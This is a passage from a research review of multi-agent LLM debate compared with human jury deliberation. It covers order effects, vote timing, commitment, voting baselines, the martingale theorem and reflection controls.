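Several recent protocols start with the evidence, but some of them keep other features of the verdict-driven style. *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a system that prepares the evidence and sorts it by side before the debate begins. One agent receives the supporting evidence, another receives the refuting evidence, and a judge decides between them.

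*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) uses a mixed procedure for logic puzzles in which agents must work out each player's role. Each agent first proposes a complete solution with confidence scores. The group then discusses one player at a time, and agents may revise the role they assigned to that player before moving on. *CollabSim* (2026), a method for studying collaboration between agents, has them vote on job candidates before and after a discussion. During the discussion, they are instructed to share evidence that others lack and not to reveal their preferences. Agents still form an early verdict, but they aren't supposed to argue from it.

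Other designs postpone the answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes voting protocols in which agents discuss for a fixed number of turns before writing a final solution. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) proposes a session that moves through phases, allows new evidence and labels each contribution by type, such as challenge or proposal. These designs could allow evidence-driven discussion, although an agent can still announce an answer in its first message unless the instructions prevent it.

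The few measurements of the effect disagree. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, gave twelve agents the personalities of the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men* and compared runs with and without an assigned first vote. Without one, the average number of vote changes rose from 2.0 to 3.3 for Llama-4-Scout and fell from 1.0 to 0.7 for GPT-4o. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury, and one Llama run without assigned votes ended in acquittal. Each condition had only three runs. The agents also kept their characters' biases and key arguments and had to declare a vote every twelve turns, so this was a weak test of evidence-driven deliberation.

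*Consilience* (2026) tests a larger change on tasks where agents hold private evidence. A controller chooses which evidence to request, which agent should supply it and when to stop. The best version averaged 83% accuracy, against 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. The controller changes several things at once, so we can't attribute the improvement to postponing the answer.

*Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that having every agent draft ideas at the start of the discussion improved performance by up to 3.3% over ordinary debate. Limiting communication so that agents exchanged only their proposed solutions after each turn improved it by up to 7.4%. Both methods aim to increase the diversity of answers, which agents may lose if they start talking before thinking about the problem separately.

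These results are compatible if the value of an evidence-first discussion depends on whether participants hold different evidence. Jurors remember different parts of a trial, and the agents in *Consilience* hold private evidence, so members of both groups can share information that others lack. In a standard debate, every agent already has the whole question. *More Debate, Same Evidence* points out that agents with a shared context can draw attention to overlooked details, but can't add a missing source by talking. Such agents may benefit more from an early independent attempt than from jointly reviewing a text they have all read.

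A group with facts to share may still use them poorly. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator got human groups to share more information without lengthening their discussions. But each participant's initial facts had favoured the same "bait" option, and information supporting that option remained more strongly associated with the group's choice than information supporting the alternatives. Participants may have kept interpreting new facts in light of their first preference.

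## How the order of speaking and the timing of votes shape the outcome

Suppose the foreperson of an evenly split jury of six asks each juror in turn for a vote before anyone has discussed the evidence. The first juror answers without knowing what the others think, while the last has heard five opinions. By the end, every juror has taken a position in front of the rest. The order of speaking, the timing of the vote and the awkwardness of retreating from a public position could each affect the verdict, even with the same jurors and evidence.

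The effects of speaking order, early voting and public commitment usually occur together, but they call for different remedies. Simultaneous voting would address the effect of order, a later vote would address the effect of timing, and a secret ballot would let jurors vote without committing themselves publicly. Few experiments cleanly separate the three effects, either in people or in AI agents.

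### Voting in turn

In 1988 James Davis and his colleagues assembled mock juries with three members who favoured conviction and three who favoured acquittal. Some juries voted simultaneously, while in others the jurors voted in turn, one faction before the other. Devine and colleagues report that the acquittal rate was 75% when the jurors who favoured acquittal voted first, 69% when everyone voted at once, and 61% when those who favoured conviction voted first.

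When jurors were polled one at a time before any discussion, those who favoured acquittal but voted fourth, after three votes to convict, switched five times as often as jurors in simultaneous polls. Nobody had yet given a reason for their vote, so this looks like simple conformity.

A year later, Davis's group reported a similar effect in juries that began with a four-to-two split. If the two minority members voted first, the next juror, who belonged to the majority, was much more likely to switch than in a simultaneous poll. Devine and colleagues call this a "local majority", because the smaller faction briefly looks like the larger one. They suggest that forepersons may sometimes create one by starting the poll with jurors who agree with them. But they think it is unclear how much polling order changes verdicts, though it should matter most when a jury is evenly split.

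In 1995, Kameda and Sugimori created a local majority in a different way. Their six-person mock juries, also split four to two, decided a capital case. Half of the juries first met in two groups of three, with both minority members in the same group, where they outnumbered the third member. When these juries came back together, they never chose the death penalty and mostly failed to reach a verdict, whereas juries that met as six from the start usually chose it. A decision scheme based only on the initial four-to-two split would predict the same verdicts for both.

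Following earlier votes can be reasonable rather than timid. In *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, people who voted in sequence used the earlier votes as information. This makes good sense when earlier voters know something that later ones don't, but less sense when everyone has watched the same trial.

### Speaking in turn

In the multi-agent debates of Du and colleagues, the agents all answer at the same time. In a sequential debate, they speak in a fixed order, and each reads everything said so far. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested whether the order makes a difference. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The stronger model spoke either first or last in each of four rounds, and a majority vote on the agents' final answers decided the result. The experiment used ten pairings of models and 798 multiple-choice questions.

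The study measured influence by how often the team ended at the strong model's answer on questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed when each answered alone. It excluded debates that ended at an answer neither side had started with.

| | Strong agent last | Strong agent first |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements that ended at the strong agent's answer | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| Correct final answers, all questions | 66.4% | 68.8% |

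Accuracy changed much less than influence. About 45% of questions counted toward the influence measure, so a shift of 21 points means that teams chose the strong agent's answer over the weak agents' on roughly nine more questions in every hundred. They gained only about two correct answers per hundred. On many of the other questions, both sides were probably wrong, or the weak agents had been right.

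Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but it could also be an effect of facing a majority. When the strong agent speaks last, it has already read two messages from copies of the same weaker model. Those copies will often agree with each other, so the strong agent faces a local majority like the one in Davis's juries. Putting the strong agent in the middle would help to separate the advantage of speaking first from the disadvantage of facing two opponents, but they didn't test that order.

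The first speaker's advantage probably doesn't come from a general tendency of models to favour whatever they read first. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) took viewpoints that agents had written independently and changed only the order in which the agents then read them. Later viewpoints had more influence. In a sequential debate, however, the first message also affects what the other agents write, so they can repeat an early answer with new arguments.

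Speaking order also affects models' verdicts on moral questions, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and selected the 1,000 that had divided commenters most. Models debated each post for up to four rounds, stopping once they agreed.

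When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their first verdicts simultaneously, they agreed on 66% of the posts. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 read its verdict before answering, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90%. When GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed on only 40%, so Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict than when the two answered independently.

Speaking order could also change the verdict in debates among all three main models, GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude third, the group cleared the person who wrote the post in over 70% of cases, in line with GPT-4.1's usual preference. This effect disappeared when Claude went second.

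### When the first vote comes

Davis's 1988 experiment also had some juries vote before any discussion and others after five minutes of it. After the delay, jurors who favoured acquittal and voted fourth no longer gave way unusually often to three opposing votes. But fourth voters who favoured conviction gave way unusually often at both times, especially after the delay. Devine and colleagues see this as a sign that a norm of leniency develops as jurors talk. In a later experiment on damages, the sums that earlier jurors named influenced later jurors most when the poll came after five minutes of discussion. Postponing a vote therefore doesn't reliably weaken the effect of order, though five minutes is a short delay.

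In work from 1981, Norbert Kerr tracked mock jurors' preferences through deliberation and found that the first shift predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did. Preferences shifted slowly at first, then faster, and rarely reversed direction. One juror's switch may encourage the next, but a good argument could also persuade some jurors sooner than others.

Repeated voting has no consistent effect. Kerr found in 1982 that juries polled at regular intervals were somewhat less likely to hang, but Davis and colleagues found in 1993 that regular polls produced longer deliberations and more hung juries.

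A clean test of vote timing would give the same AI agents the same case and vary only when they first vote. Comparisons between simultaneous and sequential debate don't isolate timing, because in a sequential debate every agent except the first gives its initial verdict both later and after reading another agent's. Ersoz's jury of AI agents doesn't test timing either, because the first poll came after twelve turns in every run.

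### Giving up a stated position

Jurors traditionally may not discuss a case until they have heard all of it, but Arizona changed this for civil trials in the 1990s. Its Rule 39(f) lets jurors discuss the evidence during breaks if all of them are present and they reserve judgement about the outcome. The committee behind the change hoped that jurors would voice tentative views and have the group test them. Critics feared that jurors would make up their minds before the defence had presented its case.

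Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, in *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, filmed 50 trials to compare juries allowed to discuss the evidence early with juries that weren't. The recordings let them trace what individual jurors said about the verdict during the trial and how they later voted, without relying on anyone's memory. Field research on early discussion has generally found no systematic bias in verdicts.

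In a 2018 study by Kerr and Jiin Jung, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*, some mock juries held a short discussion between the plaintiff's case and the defendant's. Kerr and Jung also varied whether the strong evidence for each side came early or late. The rate of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries with and without the discussion. The evidence jurors heard after the discussion counted for more, whereas the early commitment that critics had feared should have given more weight to the evidence before it. Kerr and Jung think that jurors treated the earlier evidence as "already covered" and concentrated on the rest.

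This could also explain why the field studies found no effect. If strong evidence for the plaintiff comes early in some trials and late in others, the bias will favour different sides and cancel out on average, while still affecting individual verdicts. But real jurors may have many discussions over a long trial, and a study with a single brief discussion halfway through may exaggerate the effect.

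A formal decision may be harder to set aside than a remark made during a break. In 1984, Davis and colleagues had mock juries decide three charges. Juries that convicted on one charge were more likely to convict on the next. The jurors may have been trying to stay consistent, or they may have believed the prosecution's witnesses throughout.

AI agents can be surprisingly hard to move once they have answered. In simultaneous debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models began by disagreeing on 464 of the 1,000 posts. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on six of them, and Gemini changed on 412. Yet GPT-4.1 was the model that so readily adopted Claude's verdict when it spoke second. Sachdeva and van Nuenen separate the two tendencies with a statistical model. For agent $m$, post $d$ and round $r$, each possible verdict $v$ gets the score

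$$\theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\,n^{\text{prev}}_{vd,r} + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\,n^{\text{within}}_{vd,r}$$

A higher score means a higher probability. The first two terms allow for the agent's general preference for a verdict and for the content of the post. The term with $\alpha$ applies only to the verdict that the agent gave in the previous round, so it measures inertia. The last two terms measure conformity, using the number of times the verdict has appeared in earlier rounds and in the current one. Expressed as odds ratios, the estimates are:

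| | Its own previous verdict | Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | Each matching verdict in the current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

An odds ratio of 9.20 would raise a verdict's probability from 50% to about 90%. GPT-4.1 therefore has a strong tendency to follow other models' verdicts before it has given its own, and to keep its verdict once it has given one. DeepSeek-V3.2 tended about as strongly to keep its verdict, but a verdict from another model in the same round made it less likely to give that verdict itself.

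The inertia figures probably overstate how much an agent's stated position influences its later verdicts, because the equation has no term for how the agent reads a particular post. If GPT-4.1 consistently sees one post differently from the other models, it will repeat its verdict for that reason, and the repetition will raise its inertia figure. Hiding the agent's earlier answer from it would be a better test. Each debate also ran only once, with models that are now old. Since these dilemmas have no agreed answers, the results can't show which procedure gives better verdicts.

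### Twelve agents who wouldn't agree

Ersoz's simulation of *12 Angry Men* was a more extreme test of stated positions. In the film, a jury begins eleven to one for convicting an 18-year-old of stabbing his father, and the lone dissenter gradually wins over the rest. Each agent in the simulation played a juror, and in most runs its role included that juror's starting vote. Every agent also had a case file with eight items of evidence. A separate model chose who spoke next, and a run ended when the agents were unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change.

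In some of the runs with assigned votes, Ersoz added a rule that told the agents to weigh all the evidence fairly and included the line "Do not cling to your first instinct". Llama-4-Scout's average number of vote changes rose from 2.0 to 6.0 (5, 5 and 8 in the three runs), while GPT-4o's stayed at 1.0. All of these runs still ended in a hung jury, as did nearly all the others.

The agents mostly kept their individual starting votes, whichever side they were on, so deliberation neither ratified the majority's early verdict nor produced an acquittal. Acquittal required eleven agents to switch, whereas conviction required only the dissenter to give in, as a lone human juror very probably would have done.

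The only acquittal came in a Llama run without assigned votes. It took six vote changes, so at least six of the twelve agents must already have favoured acquittal at the first poll, and a lone dissenter can't have persuaded a large majority.

The roles may explain much of the deadlock. One describes a juror as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty", and an agent that plays him well won't change its vote. Some agents, especially Llama's, also declared the jury unanimous when it wasn't, and even wrote "THE END." They seem to have been finishing a script. The runs were also short, at 36 to 84 turns, or an average of three to seven per agent.

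Ersoz attributes the difference between the models to how intensively they were trained on human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model which responses to prefer. GPT-4o supposedly had more of this training, which made it more rigid. A comparison of two models can't support this claim, because they differ in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-4o. Ersoz acknowledges both problems and says that the model choosing the speakers may also have influenced the results. The experiment had very few runs and used one criminal case and two models that are now outdated, so it mainly shows how firmly agents can hold a position written into their instructions.

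### Secret ballots and simultaneous answers

Devine and colleagues recommend that judges suggest secret ballots to juries. A secret ballot prevents order effects, and a majority can't pressure dissenters without knowing who they are. They also recommend that judges tell jurors that an early vote doesn't bind them.

Experiments give this advice only partial support. *The effects of jury size and polling method* (Kerr and MacCoun, 1985) compared public and secret polls in mock juries drawn from 612 undergraduates. Polling method made no difference to verdicts when the evidence clearly favoured one side. In close cases, public polls made six-person juries less likely to hang, as you would expect if public polls put pressure on dissenters. But they made twelve-person juries more likely to hang. Perhaps a dissenter in a larger jury is more likely to have allies, and a public vote reveals who they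 are. This would fit the behaviour of Kameda and Sugimori's juries. However, Kerr and MacCoun judged how close a case was by how long juries deliberated, and a deadlocked jury deliberates for a long time whatever the evidence.

For AI agents, the usual remedy is to have them all answer at once, which *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) describes as a way to cancel out speaking order. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, notes that simultaneous answers reduce ordering bias and let the agents run in parallel, but leave conflicting or redundant answers that must be reconciled. Some systems therefore alternate between phases in which agents answer independently and phases in which they reply in turn.

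In simultaneous debate, each agent reads the others' answers from the second round onwards, so the ballot isn't secret. The program has to list those answers in some order, and Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that the last ones listed will have an advantage. CollabSim comes closer to a secret ballot because its agents keep their preferences to themselves during the discussion.

Xu and colleagues tried a different remedy for sequential debates, instructing the strong agent to be less agreeable. When it spoke last, this raised its influence by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points. Instructing it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. When the weak agents were also told to be more deferential, the strong agent gained even more influence, but the team did slightly worse than when only the strong agent had instructions. Even with the strong agent last, teams without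 these instructions scored 66.4%, against 62.3% for the strong model alone, so the weak agents evidently contribute something. The remedy also requires knowing in advance which agent is strongest, and anyone who knows that could let it speak first instead.

The most drastic option is to abolish discussion. In *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries*, Elster notes that classical Athens kept jurors' votes independent by forbidding them to deliberate and having them vote in secret, as Brazil does today. Elster adds that nobody can check whether such juries are more accurate, because that would require an infallible way to establish the facts, which would make juries unnecessary. With AI agents, researchers can test this on questions with known answers by comparing a full debate with a simple vote on the initial answers.

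## The argument that debate among copies of a model adds nothing to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting and concluded that the vote accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. To explain the result, they proved that in their model of debate, an agent's expected chance of giving the right answer stays the same however many rounds the debate lasts. The proof relies on strong assumptions about how agents use each other's messages, and readers can easily mistake it for a proof that agents never change their minds.

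### Debate and voting on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues ran debates of two, three or five rounds among five copies of a small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The copies answered seven sets of 100 to 300 questions, which covered arithmetic, school maths problems, professional medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and picking the more helpful or harmless of two texts. In decentralised debates each copy read all the others' responses, in sparse debates each read only some of them, and in centralised debates one copy combined all the responses. For the vote, the researchers counted the copies' initial answers.

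| Average accuracy over the seven sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Worst debate setting | 65.5% | 56.7% |
| Best debate setting | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on initial answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes mostly from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate scored 84%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and a two-round decentralised debate averaged 73.4%. The best of the nine debate settings beat the vote on five of the seven sets, by one to three points, though choosing the best of nine after seeing the results biases the comparison towards debate. For Llama, the vote beat every debate setting on five sets. Debate sometimes matched the vote and sometimes did much worse, and each round required another five responses.

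The results were similar in smaller tests with Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4. All the models in these tests are now old. When the researchers gave the Qwen2.5-7B agents different professions, debate did slightly better than the vote in medicine (84.2% against 82.4%) but worse in school maths (89.0% against 93.7%). Batra and colleagues also found that debate improved little on the first vote and made agents more likely to be wrong together.

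Some earlier evidence for debate may come from how researchers extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' extraction method on school maths, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they instead told the agents to write their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

### A model that counts answers

In Choi and colleagues' model, each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer. These weights define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from that distribution and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Its overall chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the total weight.

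After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, itself included. Suppose an agent's weights add up to $S$ and it gives the right answer with probability $p$. If it then reads $n$ answers, of which $c$ are right, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{Sp + c}{S + n}$$

If all the agents are identical, each of the $n$ answers is right with probability $p$, so the expected value of $c$ is $np$. The expected value of $p'$ is therefore $(Sp + np)/(S + n)$, which equals $p$.

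Take three identical agents with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one. Each has a probability of 2/3 of answering correctly. On average, two of their three answers will be right, which takes the weights from (2, 1) to (4, 2), and the probability is still 2/3. In any single debate, though, it can go up or down:

| Right answers among the three | Chance | New weights | New probability of a right answer |
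|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | (5, 1) | 5/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | (4, 2) | 2/3 |
| 1 | 6/27 | (3, 3) | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/27 | (2, 4) | 1/3 |

The last column, weighted by the chances, averages exactly 2/3. The same reasoning applies to the next round, whichever row the agents are in. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that it changes at random but its expected next value always equals its present value.

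A vote on the initial answers is right in the top two rows, which together occur 20 times in 27. Voting alone therefore raises accuracy from 67% for a single agent to about 74% for the group.

The theorem concerns each agent's accuracy, but the same model also gives the accuracy of a vote held after the debate. If the three agents debate for one round and then vote, the vote is right 176 times in 243, or about 72%. This is slightly worse than voting without debating, because all three agents have updated on the same three answers and are more likely to make the same mistake.

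The 74% figure also depends on the agents' errors being independent. *TRACE* (2026) gives a standard approximation in which $n$ agents whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\bar\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three agents are equivalent to one and a half. Voting helps only when the right answer is the most likely one. If each agent had a 1/3 chance of being right, the vote would succeed 7 times in 27, or 26%.

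To test the martingale prediction, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds of debate. They describe the results as essentially flat, and Qwen's accuracy in medicine did stay at about 80%. But in formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%. The series also starts at round 1, so it appears to leave out the initial answers, which the paper's notation counts as round 0. Qwen agents working alone got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, but their average in round 1 was 54%. The first exchange therefore seems to have lowered accuracy sharply, which a martingale doesn't predict.

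### Changing answers without getting closer to the truth

Agents can change their answers even when their average accuracy stays flat. In the example with three agents, each has a 10 in 27 chance (37%) of giving a different answer in the next round. Half of these changes go from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, so average accuracy stays at 2/3. Transcripts would show frequent changes, but some would have happened even if the agents hadn't read their peers' answers. Experiments with a reflection control can detect this.

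The word "martingale" can also mislead, because a perfectly rational agent's beliefs form a martingale from its own point of view. Suppose you think a claim is 50% likely and are about to see the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. The result will move your belief to either 80% or 20%, and you consider both equally likely, so your expected belief is still 50%. If you expected to become more confident tomorrow, you should already be more confident today. Researchers can use this to test for bias, since a rational agent shouldn't be able to predict which way its own belief will move.

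Now suppose a friend already knows that the claim is true. Your friend expects the test to favour the claim 80% of the time, so your expected belief in the truth is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

From your friend's point of view, good evidence should move you towards the truth, from 50% to 68% on average. If the claim were false, your belief that it was false would rise by the same amount.

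The theorem concerns the probability of the correct answer, and it rules out an upward drift in that probability. It doesn't limit how often agents change their minds or how far their confidence moves.

Beliefs in the model don't drift on average because a peer's answer contains no new information. The answer is a random draw from the same weights that the agent already holds, yet the agent counts it as new evidence. The agents also never see reasons, so peers' answers can influence them only through conformity. Choi and colleagues built the model this way, so it doesn't show that real language models ignore reasons.

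### What changes when agents differ

The theorem requires that each agent's probability of being right equal the average probability among the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. Choi and colleagues show that agents arranged in a line or a ring may not meet it, because they read different answers and their beliefs diverge.

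Agents with different abilities may not meet it either, but their gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose A has weights of (9, 1) and B has weights of (3, 7), so A is right 90% of the time and B 30%. After they read both answers, A's expected accuracy falls to 85% and B's rises to 35%, so the average stays at 60%. If A's weights were (90, 10) instead, A's accuracy would barely fall and the average would rise to about 62%. So mixing abilities helps if the better agent is also harder to sway.

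In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose varying the initial answers instead. They draw ten answers from one model and start the debate with five that include as many distinct answers as possible. As they point out, the debate is still a martingale, but at least one copy is more likely to start with the right answer. The share of debates with at least one correct initial answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

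Their proof that choosing varied starting answers helps assumes that debates with more distinct starting answers are at least as likely to succeed. That won't always be true. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the selected five will include both wrong answers, so the share of right answers falls from 80% to 60%. In ordinary debates, Zhu and colleagues found a tiny correlation between the variety of initial answers and the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). Part of the benefit may come from drawing ten answers instead of five, and a vote over all ten could have tested this.

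### Giving some peers more weight

In the theorem, every answer adds one to the count. Suppose instead that right answers in the earlier example count double because agents state them more confidently. Each agent's expected accuracy then rises from 67% to about 74% in a single round. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, belief in the right answer tends to rise if more confident answers are more often right and agents weight them accordingly.

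Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs. Each agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer, and the training rewarded it for answering correctly and for being confident only when it was right. Averaging their results over six benchmarks gives:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
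| Diverse starts | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Diverse starts and confidence training | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Diverse starts and training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |

The full method beat the vote by about two points, but the trained agents may simply have become better at answering questions. The training used four of the six benchmarks, and the comparison doesn't include a vote among trained agents. The last two rows are a fairer test of confidence because both involve training. In that comparison, confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. When Zhu and colleagues started debates from the untrained Qwen's initial answers, the trained agents also corrected more mistakes and kept more right answers. This is reasonable, though modest, evidence of upward drift.

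Choi and colleagues tried to create drift without training. In one version, agents had a 30% chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer. In two-round decentralised debates, this raised Qwen's average from 73.3% to 76.3%, just below the vote's 76.9%. Copying the majority helps because the majority is right more often than a single agent. In the model's three-agent example, an agent that always copied it would be right 74% of the time instead of 67%. Copying improves each agent's accuracy, but it can't make the group more accurate than the vote being copied.

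In another version, the researchers used the answer key to lock in any right answer as soon as an agent gave it. Five-round debates then averaged 82.9%, against 70.8% without the lock. This method only works on questions whose answers are already known, but it shows how much agents could gain if they could recognise right answers and keep them.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, try to find the agents worth following by asking each one to predict what the others believe. Their idea is that an agent that knows the right answer may also foresee the common mistake, while agents that make the mistake expect everyone to agree with them. If agent $i$ predicts that its peers' average belief is $\hat q_i$, and the actual average is $\bar Q_{-i}$, its score and new weight are

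$$S_i = 1 - \lVert \hat q_i - \bar Q_{-i} \rVert^2, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{\eta S_i}$$

where $\eta$ controls how quickly good predictions earn influence. Liu and colleagues set it to 2 and square the weights in the final decision. They call the method AceMAD.

Suppose four agents put 90% on the wrong one of two answers, and a fifth puts 90% on the right one. Each of the four predicts that its peers put 10% on the right answer, but the fifth agent raises the actual average to 30%, so each scores 0.92. The fifth predicts its peers correctly and scores 1. If no agent's beliefs or predictions change, the fifth agent's influence relative to each of the others grows by about 38% a round, and after five rounds it outweighs the other four combined.

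But the fifth agent would score just as well if it were wrong and knew that everyone disagreed with it. Someone who believes the earth is flat can predict quite accurately what other people believe about its shape. Liu and colleagues' proof of upward drift assumes that the agent with the right answer is the one that understands the others' mistake.

Their experiments also favour minority answers. They chose questions that a single agent got right less than 40% of the time, and set up one agent in five to think critically and answer more variably than the rest. The majority is usually wrong on such questions, so almost any method that strengthens dissenters will look good. Testing easier questions, where the majority is usually right, would show how often the method promotes a mistaken dissenter.

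With GPT-4o-mini, the vote averaged 19.0% over six sets of these questions, the best ordinary debate 29.6%, and three rounds of AceMAD 43.3%. The paper reports 49.9% for AceMAD and a gain of 20.3 points over ordinary debate, but the six scores it lists average 43.3%, which makes the gain 13.6 points. AceMAD was less reliable with Qwen3-235B. It beat the vote on average, by 60.6% to 43.3%, but scored 27.1% on medical questions, where the vote scored 56.5%.

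The ordinary debates in this experiment are also evidence against the theorem. When the wrong answer is more likely, voting makes a group less accurate than its members, so debate can improve on the vote even if it is a martingale. But if there are only two possible answers, the group should still do no better than a single agent. A single agent scored 20.1%, more than nine points below the best ordinary debate. This suggests that debate can produce some drift towards the truth on hard questions, although most of these questions had more than two options and simply asking the agents again might also have helped.

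### What reasons could add

The assumption that agents count answers and ignore reasons matters most for whether debate can change minds in the sense used here. In the puzzle about the chest of gems, C could have found its mistake by reading A's working, even though both were copies of one model. In Choi and colleagues' theoretical model, that working counts only as one more vote for 595.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove the opposite result using a model in which agents learn from each other's full responses. Their agents are judges that must, for example, decide which of two responses is better. Each agent considers several ways to understand the task, which the paper calls concepts, and updates its belief in each one according to how well it explains what the others wrote. The main assumptions are:

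- The true concept makes a right answer more likely than any other concept does.
- The task itself fits the true concept best.
- Agents' responses are independent once the concept is fixed.
- At least one initial response fits the true concept better than any other.

Hu and colleagues conclude from these that agents become more accurate with every round, and that the debate's final answer is right more often than the first vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes this theorem and the one by Choi and colleagues as complementary but seemingly opposed. The two can conflict because Choi and colleagues treat a peer's message as a sample of what the agent already believes, while Hu and colleagues treat it as evidence about the right way to understand the task.

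Hu and colleagues' proof has two weak points. The first is that one good response may not be enough to move a group in the right direction. Suppose one response is three times as likely under the true concept as under a false one, but two others are each twice as likely under the false one. Together, the three responses multiply the odds of the true concept by $3 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$, so the agents move away from the truth.

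The proof also assumes that the first vote is barely more accurate than the average agent and that any difference becomes negligible in large groups, but the difference tends to grow with group size. If independent agents are each right 2/3 of the time, a vote among three of them is right 74% of the time and a vote among five is right 79% of the time. Even if debate makes every agent more accurate, it has to make up this difference before it beats the vote.

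Their experiments compared a vote among seven agents with a debate of up to ten rounds, using several models and six sets of judging tasks. Debate did better in 15 of 22 comparisons, worse in six, and the same in one. Only two of the gains and three of the losses were larger than the reported margins of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six sets, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. But on a set of reasoning questions about sport, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% and Qwen2.5-7B from 76.6% to 72.2%. On another set, most groups had all seven agents right or all seven wrong by the second round.

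Model capability may explain some of this variation, since Gemini was probably the strongest model in the experiment and the only one that improved everywhere. A more capable agent may be better at telling a good argument from a bad one. *When Debate Helps* (2026) tests individual models against the martingale as a baseline and reports a similar contrast. Debate added little to the vote for Qwen2.5-3B but produced a lasting gain for the newer Qwen3-4B under the same procedure.

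## Telling peer influence from the effect of being asked again

Under the martingale theorem, agents can change their answers constantly without becoming more accurate on average, but the theorem doesn't explain why real agents change them. To attribute a change to peers, an experimenter has to know how often the same agents would have changed their answers without peers. A reflection control measures this.

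Leaving out a comparison with models that revise alone can be very misleading. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave hard arithmetic problems to ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B. A single copy that answered once got 25.6% right. Ten copies that revised their own answers twice, without seeing the others', got 61.0%, while a vote among ten copies that had debated and revised twice got 58.8%. Without the result for copies that revised alone, debate would seem to have added 33 points.

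### What a second request does by itself

Asking again can also make answers worse. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Flash to "Think again" nine times after each maths problem. Its accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. When they repeated the question instead, accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 points. On a much harder test, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly two points from the same kind of prompting.

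A simple model explains both directions. Let $f$ be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at each request, and $g$ the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If these stay constant, accuracy settles at

$$\frac{g}{f+g}$$

If $f$ is 20% and $g$ is 10%, that is 33%. A model that starts at 60% gets worse and one that starts at 10% gets better, although neither has received new information.

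The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its earlier answers to 198 difficult science questions. It changed 8.8% of them when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A reflection control therefore has to use the same wording as the debate, or it will give the wrong baseline.

### Five copies of GPT-4o

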